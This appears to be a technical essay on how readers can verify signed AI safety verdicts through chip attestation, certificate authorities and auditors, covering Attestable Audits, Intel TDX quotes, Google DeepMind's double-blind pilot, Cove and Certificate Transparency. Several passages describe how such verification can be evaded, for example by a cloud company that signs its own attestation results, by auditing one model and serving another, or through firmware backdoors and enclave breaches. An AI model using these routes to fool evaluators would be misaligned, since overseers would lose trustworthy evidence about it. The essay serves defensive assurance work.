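# Chip makers, certificate authorities and auditors as roots of trust for AI safety verdicts

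## What a signed safety verdict asks its reader to trust

An AI safety verdict is a stated result of testing or auditing an AI model or the company behind it. It may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a pass, or a finding that a model refuses to help with certain crimes. Government institutes, non-profit evaluators, commercial auditors and the AI companies themselves all issue verdicts. The customers, insurers and regulators who act on verdicts hardly ever watch the testing, so they have to decide whether to believe the document they are given.

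Readers usually can't repeat the test themselves. AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. Auditors also keep their test questions secret, because a model that has trained on the questions scores well even if it behaves badly elsewhere.

The auditor, or the machine that ran the test, can attach a digital signature to the verdict, which any outsider can check by computer. But the check relies on a key, and the reader needs another party or component to confirm that the key is genuine, then another to confirm that one. The chain ends at a party or component whose honesty and security the reader simply assumes. This is the root of trust, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *roots of trust* defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".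 For AI safety verdicts there are three main candidates: the manufacturer of the processor that ran the test, the certificate authority that certifies who owns each key, and the auditor who issued the verdict.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of practically any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) produce hashes of 160 to 512 bits. They count as secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Changing a single character of a file almost certainly changes its hash. An AI company can therefore publish a model's hash without revealing the model, and anyone who later has a copy can check whether it is the same model.

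A digital signature needs two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software usually hashes it and computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The reader's software uses the public key to check the signature against the message. A successful check shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly this text, as the check fails if even one comma has changed since signing.

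A valid signature doesn't establish who made it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) gives the example of a stranger who generates a working pair of keys and could then sign any text and claim the signature is the US President's. The signature would pass the mathematical check, so a reader also needs proof of who owns the key.

Certificates supply that proof. A certificate is a short file that ties a public key to a named owner, and a certificate authority (CA) signs it after checking that the name is right. The reader then needs the CA's public key and a reason to think it belongs to the CA. A higher CA can certify that key, and the chain continues up to a root certificate that the reader's software already holds. Browsers and operating systems ship with a list of these root certificates, called the trust store.

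### Remote attestation and its roles

When an AI company tests its own model and signs the score, the signature shows that the company stands behind the number. It cannot show that the company ran the test, or ran it on the model it names, because the company's own software wrote every field of the record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the problem this way: "The witness is also the suspect". Evidence of what ran has to come from a layer below the software that the company controls.

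Some modern processors can isolate an enclave, which is a part of the computer or a whole virtual machine with memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the enclave starts, the platform hashes the software loaded into it, and each hash is called a measurement. The platform then signs a statement of the measurements, called an attestation report, with a private attestation key. Someone elsewhere compares the measurements with the values that the right software would give. This procedure is called remote attestation.

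AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, lists what goes into a report on its Nitro Enclaves: separate hashes of the whole software image, the operating-system kernel and the application, plus some identifiers of the host. Comparing these hashes with the expected values matters as much as checking the signature. An enclave that starts in debug mode still yields a report, but with zeros in place of the hashes, so a verifier who checked only the signature would not know what had run.

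The attestation key needs someone to vouch for it too, so there is a certificate chain here as well. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, each report carries the certificate for its signing key together with the certificates above it. The verifier checks every signature and every validity date, up to a root certificate with a lifetime of 30 years. Nothing sits above that root. The verifier downloads it from AWS, compares it with a fingerprint on AWS's web page, and takes it as given from then on. (The web page itself arrives over a connection that an ordinary web CA authenticates, so the hardware root and the web's roots are less separate than they look.)

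*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties involved. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's answer. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure and sign as it should. Someone must also supply reference values, the measurements that the right software would produce. One organisation can hold several of these roles, which matters a good deal for AI companies that own their own clouds.

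In this vocabulary, a root of trust is usually a component that produces no evidence about itself and is backed only by an endorsement. Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. A valid certificate chain identifies the root a verdict depends on but is not evidence that the root is trustworthy. Sokolov concedes the same limit for hardware attestation in general, which he says moves the question of trust to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

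The IETF document describes two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. For a safety verdict, the models differ partly in who chooses the verifier. In the passport model the AI company chooses, and the customer can only accept or refuse that verifier's key.

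*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks on a report. The signature must lead back to the processor manufacturer's root. The measurement must match a reference value that the relying party trusts. The report must also contain a nonce, an unpredictable number that the relying party has just sent, so that a dishonest operator cannot replay an old report from a machine that has since changed.

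These checks work against crude cheating. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system on AWS enclaves that attests that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. When they tried to fool it, altering a line of the guardrail's code produced a wrong measurement in all 10 attempts. Altering a random byte of the report broke the signature in all 100 attempts, and altering the agent's answer caused a hash mismatch in all 100. These are easy attacks, though. None of them targets the attestation key or the platform that does the measuring, and the whole experiment assumes that AWS is honest.

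### The Attestable Audits protocol

The clearest worked example of a signed safety verdict comes from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Cambridge. It describes a protocol for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other and who use a third party's machine. The threat model includes attackers who can tamper with the network and others who have physical or administrator access to the machine.

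1. The auditor agrees the test, meaning its code and its data, with a regulator. An enclave then starts from a public software image, generates a fresh key pair and publishes an attestation report containing the measurements of the image and the new public key.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the report. If the measurements are right, the provider encrypts the model so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
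3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test on the model in a sandbox (a walled-off area from which neither can interfere with the rest of the program) and arrives at a single overall result. It hashes the model and the test, obtains an attestation report that binds the result to the two hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no unnoticed changes. Then it shuts down.
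4. Later a user wants to talk to the model. A new enclave fetches the audit record from the log and includes it in its own opening report. The provider loads the model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. The user checks the report, sends an encrypted prompt, and gets back an answer with a report that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

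The provider never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and the user sees neither but still learns from a few signatures that the model now answering has a certain score on a certain test. Some of this depends on things that are easy to miss.

The hardware measures only the software image. Model weights are too large to include in the image, so they are loaded while the enclave is running, and the program inside it hashes them. AWS's signature covers those hashes as data supplied by the program. AWS therefore vouches for the program, but the reader must trust the program to identify the model and report the test correctly. A bug in the program could produce a false verdict with a genuine signature, so Schnabl and colleagues have good reason to require that the image and its build scripts be public.

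Anyone can rebuild a public image and compute its measurements, but outsiders can't do that for the test or the model because they are secret. A user who reads in the log that a model with one hash got a certain score on a test with another hash still needs someone to confirm that the second hash belongs to, say, the regulator's approved test for dangerous chemistry, because the attestation report contains the hash but not the test's name. The auditor or the regulator has to publish the match under its own name, so the user again relies on ordinary signatures and certificates.

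Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the result to the two hashes, but the pseudocode in their appendix signs only the hashes and publishes the result beside them. This is probably a slip, since the intention is clear, but a programmer who copied the pseudocode would leave the result outside the signature, where anyone passing the record along could change it. Their published protocols also omit replay protection and key rotation, both of which they say a real deployment needs.

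Finally, the protocol lets a provider audit a compressed copy of a model and then serve the full one. An enclave compresses the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and attests that the compressed copy came from the full model. This attestation does not establish that the two behave alike, which is what matters for a safety test and has to be checked empirically.

### What the prototype cost, and what has happened since

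Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that include attempts to draw out toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. In the table below, a token is a fragment of a word.

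| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Each token cost about 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on the same number of ordinary cores, mostly because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. On the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which its conclusion presents as the cost of the enclave prototype, but that is the ratio between ordinary processors and the GPU. The difference in time was even larger, since 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours at the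 enclave's speed and a little over eight minutes at the GPU's.

Most of that penalty comes from running a language model without a GPU, and relatively little from the isolation. The test scores are what one would expect of a compressed model. The uncompressed model did noticeably better on MMLU, partly because of other differences in set-up. The gap in toxic replies is about one reply in 500, far too small to support a conclusion.

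The prototype described above dates from 2025, and the hardware has since improved. Its designers guessed that enclaves with GPU support would reduce the overhead to about five times. In *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues reported running a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave that spanned an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing NVIDIA. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, judged the answers. An earlier pilot in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only the obsolete GPT-2 on five rows of data. Trask and colleagues say the bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

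The pilot was mainly about secrecy and is weaker as proof to outsiders. Some of Google's code for running the model stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected, a limit it knowingly accepted. Outsiders cannot independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its measurement, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the IETF's terms, Google owned the model under test, ran the machine and acted as verifier, and Intel and NVIDIA endorsed the chips. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google and list it among the things to improve. The Cambridge prototype had a milder version of the same problem. AWS names its own hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers, as the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves, so AWS was both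 the cloud operator and the hardware root, but it had no model in the test.

### Four claims inside one verdict

A sentence such as "this model passed the auditor's test" packs together several claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

The claim of authorship is that the named auditor issued the verdict. The claim of execution is that the stated code ran on the stated data and gave the stated result. The claim of deployment is that the model tested is the one the relying party is using now. The claim of meaning is that the test shows what the auditor says it shows, for example that passing a set of chemistry questions is a reason to believe the model won't help anyone make a nerve agent.

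Bicakci makes one of these distinctions in a related case, where a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. Attestation can establish that the declared model and scoring rubric processed the unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair or scientifically right. The four claims, grouped by root of trust, are as follows.

| Claim | Chip maker | Certificate authority | Auditor |
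|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship: the named auditor said it | No; a report identifies a platform and a program | Yes, by tying the auditor's key to its name | Only by keeping its private key safe |
| Execution: the stated computation ran | Yes, if the verifier knows the right measurements | No | By its word, if it ran or watched the test |
| Deployment: it ran on the model now in use | Yes, if the model in service also runs in an enclave | No; it can identify a company's website, but not the model behind it | By its word, and only for as long as it keeps checking |
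| Meaning: the test shows what the auditor says | No | No | Yes, by its judgement alone |

No column in the table covers all four rows. The auditor's column comes closest, but its entries on execution and deployment are unsupported assertions, which attestation was meant to replace. Authorship is the only claim the auditor cannot settle by signing more things, for the reason given in the example about the President.

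The chip maker contributes most at execution, but the gap between design and practice is currently widest at deployment. The Cambridge protocol handles deployment well by producing a fresh report for every answer, and the delay need not be prohibitive. Jin and colleagues, who also attest each answer, found that producing the report took about a tenth of a second and the rest of the work took 25% to 38% longer. But the provider has to offer the service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large cloud services through which businesses use AI models, do not offer enclave-protected inference through their programming interfaces. However good the audit record is, their customers cannot check that the model answering them is the one in the record, and must take the provider's word for it.

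Hardware cannot establish what a verdict means. One of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues attested caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data, and the attestation would have been equally valid for every item the guardrail missed. They warn developers against advertising an attestation as proof of safety.

A relying party can do without some roots of trust more easily than others. A regulator who knows the auditor can collect the auditor's public key in person and skip the certificate authority. A customer who accepts the auditor's word that the test ran, and the provider's word about which model is in service, does not need to trust the chip maker. Without the auditor, the relying party would have to judge the test, which it cannot do when the questions are secret.

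## The case for trusting the chip maker

Intel has little stake in whether a chatbot passes a safety test. It sells processors to banks, hospitals and retailers as well as to AI companies, and all of them can rely on the same attestation signatures. Faking a report for one AI company would earn Intel almost nothing, and if the fake were discovered, every other customer would have a reason to leave. The AI company, by contrast, wants a good score, and its auditor may want to be hired again. This difference in incentives is the main argument for ending the chain of trust at a chip maker.

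Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave prevents a dishonest cloud operator from cheating a customer without the chip maker's help. Without an enclave, the operator could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. The customer therefore needs to believe only that the two companies are unlikely to conspire, even if neither is honest.

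The check is also mechanical. Software compares hashes and signatures, and two verifiers with the same reference values get the same answer. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, draws the contrast with human inspectors: all parties can examine code "down to the byte" and prove it correct, which nobody can do with a person. (Proving things about a whole operating system is a good deal harder than that makes it sound.)

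Finally, enclaves let the company keep its weights secret and the evaluator keep its questions secret. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to protect a benchmark, so without enclaves the evaluator usually has to send its questions to the company it is testing. Pure cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer, but it would be several orders of magnitude slower, according to Gloria Z (2026) in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Gloria Z adds that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use enclaves to offer privacy to ordinary users. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing something similar. Chip makers therefore have commercial reasons to maintain this technology even if nobody uses it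 for safety audits.

The argument that chip makers are indifferent to the results applies better to Intel and AMD than to NVIDIA, which earns most of its revenue from AI and has invested in several AI companies. Even so, forging one company's benchmark score would be a poor way to protect those investments, given what NVIDIA would risk.

### The Intel chain, step by step

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine. Two detailed accounts from 2025 agree on most of the steps in TDX attestation: *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, in which the Athens security firm CENSUS reports its tests on Google's cloud, and *Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues.

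1. As the virtual machine starts, the platform records hashes in a set of registers. One covers the machine's initial memory, typically its firmware. Others cover the firmware's settings, the operating-system kernel and the applications. A further hash identifies the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps the virtual machine isolated.
2. The virtual machine requests a report of these hashes and adds 64 bytes of its own. In a safety test, those bytes could be a single hash that covers the model, the test, the result and the verifier's nonce. At this stage only software on the same physical machine can check the report.
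3. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside it. The quoting enclave signs the report with the attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip. CENSUS says that nobody stores or exports that secret. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
4. A second Intel enclave on the same machine checks the quoting enclave and signs its attestation key, using a provisioning certification key (PCK). The PCK depends on the individual processor and on its patch level.
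5. Intel's certificate service issues a certificate for the public half of the PCK. Through the same service, Intel distributes revocation lists and information on security versions.
6. An intermediate Intel authority signs the PCK certificate, and Intel's root certificate sits above that authority. The verifier checks every signature up to the root and then compares the measurements and the nonce with the values it expects.

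The verifier must also look up the platform's security-version status by comparing the firmware version numbers in the quote with tables that Intel publishes. Intel defines "UpToDate" as fully patched with no known advisories. "SWHardeningNeeded" means fully patched but with a vulnerability that only a change to the program inside the enclave can fix. "ConfigurationNeeded" means that somebody must change the hardware settings, and "OutOfDate" means that the machine lacks patches.

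A person has to decide which of these statuses to accept before the check can be mechanical. To decide sensibly about "SWHardeningNeeded", that person would have to read the enclave's code to see whether it already contains the fix. The check also depends on Intel's continued service. Intel currently sets the tables and revocation lists to expire 30 days after download, and it eventually stops returning a positive result for a processor that has passed the end of its servicing life.

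The two accounts differ on who holds the private half of the PCK. CENSUS writes that only Intel can access it, while Rezabek and colleagues describe an enclave deriving it on the machine. Intel's documentation suggests that both Intel and the enclave can derive it. Servers with several processors send Intel their provisioning root keys when they register, and Intel derives the PCK from them. Under one registration policy, Intel discards the root keys immediately afterwards, and a flag in the certificate records that it did.

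Whether Intel keeps those keys matters mainly because a thief could copy them and certify fake attestation keys for real machines. It matters less if Intel itself is dishonest, because Intel owns the root certificate and can certify any key it likes. CENSUS concludes that clients should inspect the measurements themselves and not just accept an attestation service's verdict. That would help against a careless service, but it would not catch a forger with Intel's keys, who would fill in the right measurements.

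### AMD, NVIDIA and AWS

AMD's SEV-SNP also isolates a whole virtual machine. A secure processor on the chip signs the report with a key that AMD certifies, so there is no quoting enclave. As with Intel, the signing key depends on the firmware's security version. Trask and colleagues note that this prevents a platform from passing off old firmware as new.

For a safety verdict, the more important difference is what each company's hardware measures. Rezabek and colleagues point out that AMD measures the virtual machine only at launch and has no counterpart to Intel's registers for software that loads later. Model weights nearly always load after launch. On an Intel machine, the program can add the model's hash to an append-only register. On an AMD machine, the program can still put the hash in its attestation report, but the verifier has no hardware record of the loading order.

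Large language models mostly run on GPUs, which Intel's and AMD's signatures do not cover. NVIDIA's H100 has its own certificate chain, which leads up to NVIDIA. Each chip generates an attestation key from its own identity, and a component on the chip measures the GPU's firmware. Gloria Z explains that the software inside the virtual machine should fetch the GPU's report during start-up, after which the processor and GPU can encrypt the traffic between them. The verifier must then trust both manufacturers, because either could make the result wrong. It must also trust the program in the virtual machine to have checked the GPU properly.

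*Attestable Audits* and the Google pilot both used small models, which leaves open whether the approach works for large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, described NVIDIA's technology as suitable for bounded checks on a single GPU but not for attesting the training of a frontier model. It said NVIDIA had promised support for many GPUs at once in a later generation. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step.

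AWS Nitro Enclaves differ more fundamentally because the cloud operator is also the hardware root. The collusion argument doesn't apply, since no separate manufacturer would have to join a conspiracy. A relying party can still reasonably trust Nitro for a test of somebody else's model, as in the Cambridge prototype, because AWS probably has no stake in the score. But Amazon also trains models, and for tests of those, the relying party would have little more than Amazon's word.

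Gloria Z gives an example involving Nitro that applies to audits on any platform. A user runs an AI agent in an enclave and uses attestation to confirm that it is exactly the right software. The agent then sends each prompt to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the enclave. An auditor who ran only the test program in an enclave and queried the model over the internet would likewise have good proof of which questions were sent but none of which model answered.

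### When the cloud company checks the report

A relying party can check an Intel quote on its own, using free software and Intel's public certificates. CENSUS did this on the family of Google machines that Google later used for its pilot. Many customers would prefer to send the quote to a service and get back a signed answer. Intel offers such a service, called Trust Authority, and CENSUS counts it as an additional trust anchor, which the client must also authenticate. But anyone who checks an Intel quote already trusts Intel, so using the service requires little additional trust.

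Google and Microsoft also run services of this kind, and the change is larger with theirs. With Google's, the customer holds a statement, signed by Google, that Google has seen a satisfactory quote. If the customer never receives the quote, it has no Intel signature to check. According to the collusion argument, two companies would have to cheat together, but under this arrangement the cloud company can cheat alone. Trask and colleagues evidently see the problem. In their general description of enclaves, each participant verifies the report itself and nobody has to trust a central verification service, but in the pilot they relied on Google's.

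Microsoft deals with part of this by publishing its criteria. According to Bicakci, Azure's confidential inferencing service runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and has a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message). Azure also adds its own layer, the paravisor, beneath the customer's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues report that the paravisor's code was closed before Microsoft released an open version called OpenHCL. Outsiders could not have learned what the closed version did from its hash.

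A simple improvement would be to attach the original quote to the cloud company's signed answer. Most readers would ignore it, but a suspicious one could follow the chain of signatures to Intel. That reader would still need reference values from somewhere other than the cloud company, and these are often harder to get.

### What a relying party has to assume

Anyone who accepts a hardware-attested verdict is assuming all of the following.

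1. The design has no exploitable flaw. The isolation must hold against an operator who controls all the software around the enclave. Rezabek and colleagues cite research in which a malicious hypervisor extracted secrets from the memory of a protected virtual machine.
2. The manufacturer generated the keys properly and has kept them secret. This covers the secrets in each chip, any copies the manufacturer keeps, and the keys that sign certificates. CENSUS adds that Intel processors of the same microarchitecture share a single 128-bit key, which encrypts the individual secrets in the fuses.
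3. The firmware is honest. The lowest layers of software in the processor are closed, and outsiders cannot rebuild them.
4. The published measurements match source code that somebody competent has read.
5. No government has compelled the vendor to cheat. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and AWS are all American companies. A secret order to certify one extra key would lead to reports that pass every check, a worry that is most acute when rival states want to verify each other's conduct.
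6. Nobody has tampered with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues note that Intel and AMD both exclude active physical attacks from what they protect against, although researchers have carried them out with equipment costing under $1,000. Standard reports also don't show where the machine is, which matters a lot if the audited company has it in its own building.

Trask and colleagues argue that trusting a vendor's closed firmware adds no new party, because the same vendor already signs the attestation. They also argue that every user of a processor gets identical firmware, so a cloud operator cannot single out a victim. This second argument addresses the worry about operators well, but it is weaker against the manufacturer or a spy on its staff, because identical firmware can contain a dormant function that one particular input switches on. Outsiders could test the chip for years without finding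 it. Gloria Z, who broadly favours using enclaves to oversee AI, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with the approach.

The match between measurements and source code is the part outsiders can do most to check. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same hash. Without one, a measurement shows that some fixed program ran, but not which one. Trask and colleagues point out that honest rebuilders always get the same hash, so a single one who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Verifiers therefore don't all have to rebuild the program themselves.

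CENSUS tried this on Google's cloud with a standard Ubuntu system. It predicted the kernel's measurement exactly. It also reproduced the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with a Google tool, although parts of that firmware's source remained opaque. It did not try to predict the register for the firmware's settings, which vary more from one start to the next. The result was encouraging but incomplete, and it took a specialist firm to get it.

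Then somebody has to read the source code. Miller describes an attack on NEAR AI, a company that runs language models in enclaves and publishes its configurations. The app developer teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July 2026. In August it noted that some control functions of the model server required no password, but it missed two other flaws. In early November an attacker used those flaws to reach the control functions and run malicious code. Attestation did not prevent this, because the vulnerable software was exactly the software that NEAR AI had published. Miller also describes an encryption weakness in a service called Venice. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed it since March.

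### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced its pilot with AVERI, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Frontier-class" is generous, because the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is the small, cheap member of a family from 2025. The pilot ran on Confidential Space, Google Cloud's product for running joint computations in enclaves.

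Google had four partners. MLCommons and AVERI supplied and ran the first set of prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the pilot as the first in which both parties protected confidential assets. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used public assets.

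PySyft runs code only after both parties approve it, which is a problem if the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues describe a workaround in which a party may black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can't see what the hidden code computes but knows that it can't leak the prompts. In the pilot, this guarantee was incomplete because some of Google's code stayed proprietary.

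*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, describes the set-up in detail but contains no test scores. Fifteen of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined.

Because Google was the model owner, cloud operator and verifier, it could have cheated without outside help. It could have run a modified system that copied the prompts while its verification service signed a statement naming the approved system. The measurements in Intel's original quote would not have matched the approved system, but an evaluator relying on Google's signed statement would not have known. Even with the quote, AVERI would have compared it with reference values that came from Google and that nobody outside the company could reproduce. The evaluators therefore had little protection against fraud by the whole company beyond Google's word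 and the difficulty of keeping it secret among its staff.

The prompts and AVERI's judgement of the answers were independent. The chips, made by Intel and NVIDIA, would still have obstructed a rogue administrator acting without help from the attestation service. The pilot also protects quite well against accidental leaks. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and they stress that such leaks are often inadvertent. Prompts are logged, and somebody later trains on the log. Encrypting the prompts from the start prevents this even if one company runs everything, provided the company means well.

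The pilot is decent evidence that Google did not accidentally train on the questions, but it offers little assurance if Google were determined to deceive. It also doesn't show customers whether the tested weights are the ones now in service. A test on another company's cloud would separate the roles of model developer and cloud provider. Google would then have to trust a competitor's enclave with its weights, roughly as it asked the evaluators to trust its own with their prompts. Gloria Z notes that Google has also described enclaves on its own AI chips. If an evaluation moved to those, Google would be the chip maker too.

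### Cove and reusable audits

The Google pilot took a lot of human coordination for two tests of one model. *Cove*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to make such audits reusable. According to the paper, each earlier audit scheme has its own custom protocol, which must re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties, the secret materials or the trust assumptions change.

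Cove instead uses attested computations as building blocks for workflows with several stages and several parties. It covers three applications of increasing complexity. The first is capability-attested inference, in which a model's answers come with attested evidence about what the model can do. The second is confidential benchmarks of the kind in *Attestable Audits*. The third is bilateral capability verification, in which two parties check claims about capabilities with each other. The code is open, and an implementation on Intel TDX runs the benchmark application from end to end.

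A shared framework should cut the human work that Trask and colleagues call the main bottleneck, because one careful review of a building block would serve every audit that uses it. A flaw in the block would also affect all of those audits, so quality matters more in a shared framework than in a one-off pilot.

Cove's implementation runs on dstack, an open platform for enclaves, in the company Phala's cloud. zkSecurity's 2025 *Audit of dstack* found that the library for verifying Intel's quotes did not check for revoked certificates, and it recommended a separate audit of that library. It also found that the process for building the virtual machine's firmware still trusted software on the host, which an enclave should not have to trust. Phala may have fixed both problems since. Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software.

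In November 2026 a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The reseller OpenRouter then cut off three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, so the fault was not in Cove's code or Intel's chips. Miller thinks the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

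## The case for trusting certificate authorities and public logs

To confirm that AVERI, and not somebody using its name, judged the answers in Google's pilot, a customer would need a certificate from a certificate authority (CA). A chip maker's signature could not have shown this. The main argument for trusting CAs is that they claim so little. A CA that certifies AVERI's key states only that the key belongs to that name, and takes no view on whether AVERI is competent or Google's model is safe. If the CA gets this wrong, the real owner of the name can recognise the mistake and has good reason to complain.

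CAs also work under published rules. For website certificates, these are the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers. The Forum amends them often, with 14 versions taking effect between May 2025 and June 2026. Outside auditors check each CA against the rules at least once a year, and the CA must publish the auditors' report.

The Forum can't enforce any of this, but browser makers can. If they remove a CA from their trust stores, its customers' websites trigger security warnings, and the customers leave. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla can each do without any particular CA. Nobody has comparable power over Intel, because a cloud company that stopped accepting Intel's root would lose attestation on all its Intel machines.

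### How a CA issues a certificate

An auditor that wants a certificate for its website generates a key pair and sends the CA the public key with a request. The rules forbid the CA from generating the pair itself, so the CA never holds the private key.

The CA then checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by issuing a random value for the applicant to place on the website or in the domain's DNS records (the internet's directory of names). An attacker who diverted internet traffic near the CA could fake the answer, so the CA repeats the check from distant places. Since June 2026 it has had to use at least four remote locations, each at least 500 km from the others, and at most one may fail to confirm the result. The minimum rises to five on 15 December. The Forum is also phasing out weaker methods, such as emailing a code to the "webmaster" address, which it will ban from March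 2028.

Control of a domain proves little about who the owner is, since anyone can register an address that looks like an auditor's. Before including an organisation's name in a certificate, the CA must confirm the name with a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as a lawyer. It must also contact the organisation through a reliable channel to confirm that the request is genuine. This is a better check, but company names are unique only within one register, so two firms in different countries could each hold a correct certificate for "AI Safety Assurance Ltd".

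Finally, the CA signs the certificate with an intermediate key. The CA uses its root key almost only to certify intermediate keys, so it can keep the root key locked away and replace a stolen intermediate key without asking every browser maker to trust a new root. To create a root key, several people, none of whom can complete the process alone, follow a written script in a secure room. An outside auditor watches, in person or on video, and reports on whether they followed the script.

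### The weakest CA in the trust store

A browser accepts a certificate for any name from any CA in its trust store, so a forger will go to the most careless CA, however careful the auditor's own CA is. In 2011, for example, attackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar to impersonate Google. Suppose, for illustration, that a trust store holds 50 independent CAs and each has a 0.1% chance per year of certifying a false key for the auditor's name. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is almost 5%, and the auditor has no dealings with 49 of the 50.

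Domain owners can reduce this risk by publishing a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to certify their domain. CAs must check the record before they issue a certificate. Because the CA itself does the checking, the record helps when somebody tries to fool an honest CA, but not when an intruder controls the CA's systems.

A better remedy for someone relying on safety verdicts is to use a much smaller trust store. Browsers need to trust many CAs because the web has hundreds of millions of domain names. An insurer that deals with ten AI auditors could accept certificates from a single CA, which would bring the risk in the example above back to 0.1%, or it could keep a list of the auditors' ten keys.

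### Certificate Transparency

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities enter their certificates in public, append-only logs, and that browsers reject any certificate without evidence of logging. A forger could still get a false certificate, but could not use it in a browser without leaving a public record.

The operator of a log might cheat too, so the log is built as a Merkle tree, which outsiders can check. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root hash. The operator signs each new root hash. With seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, the tree looks like this:

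```
                 root
              /        \
         H0123          H456
         /   \          /   \
      H01     H23    H45     H6
      / \     / \    / \
    H0   H1 H2   H3 H4  H5
```

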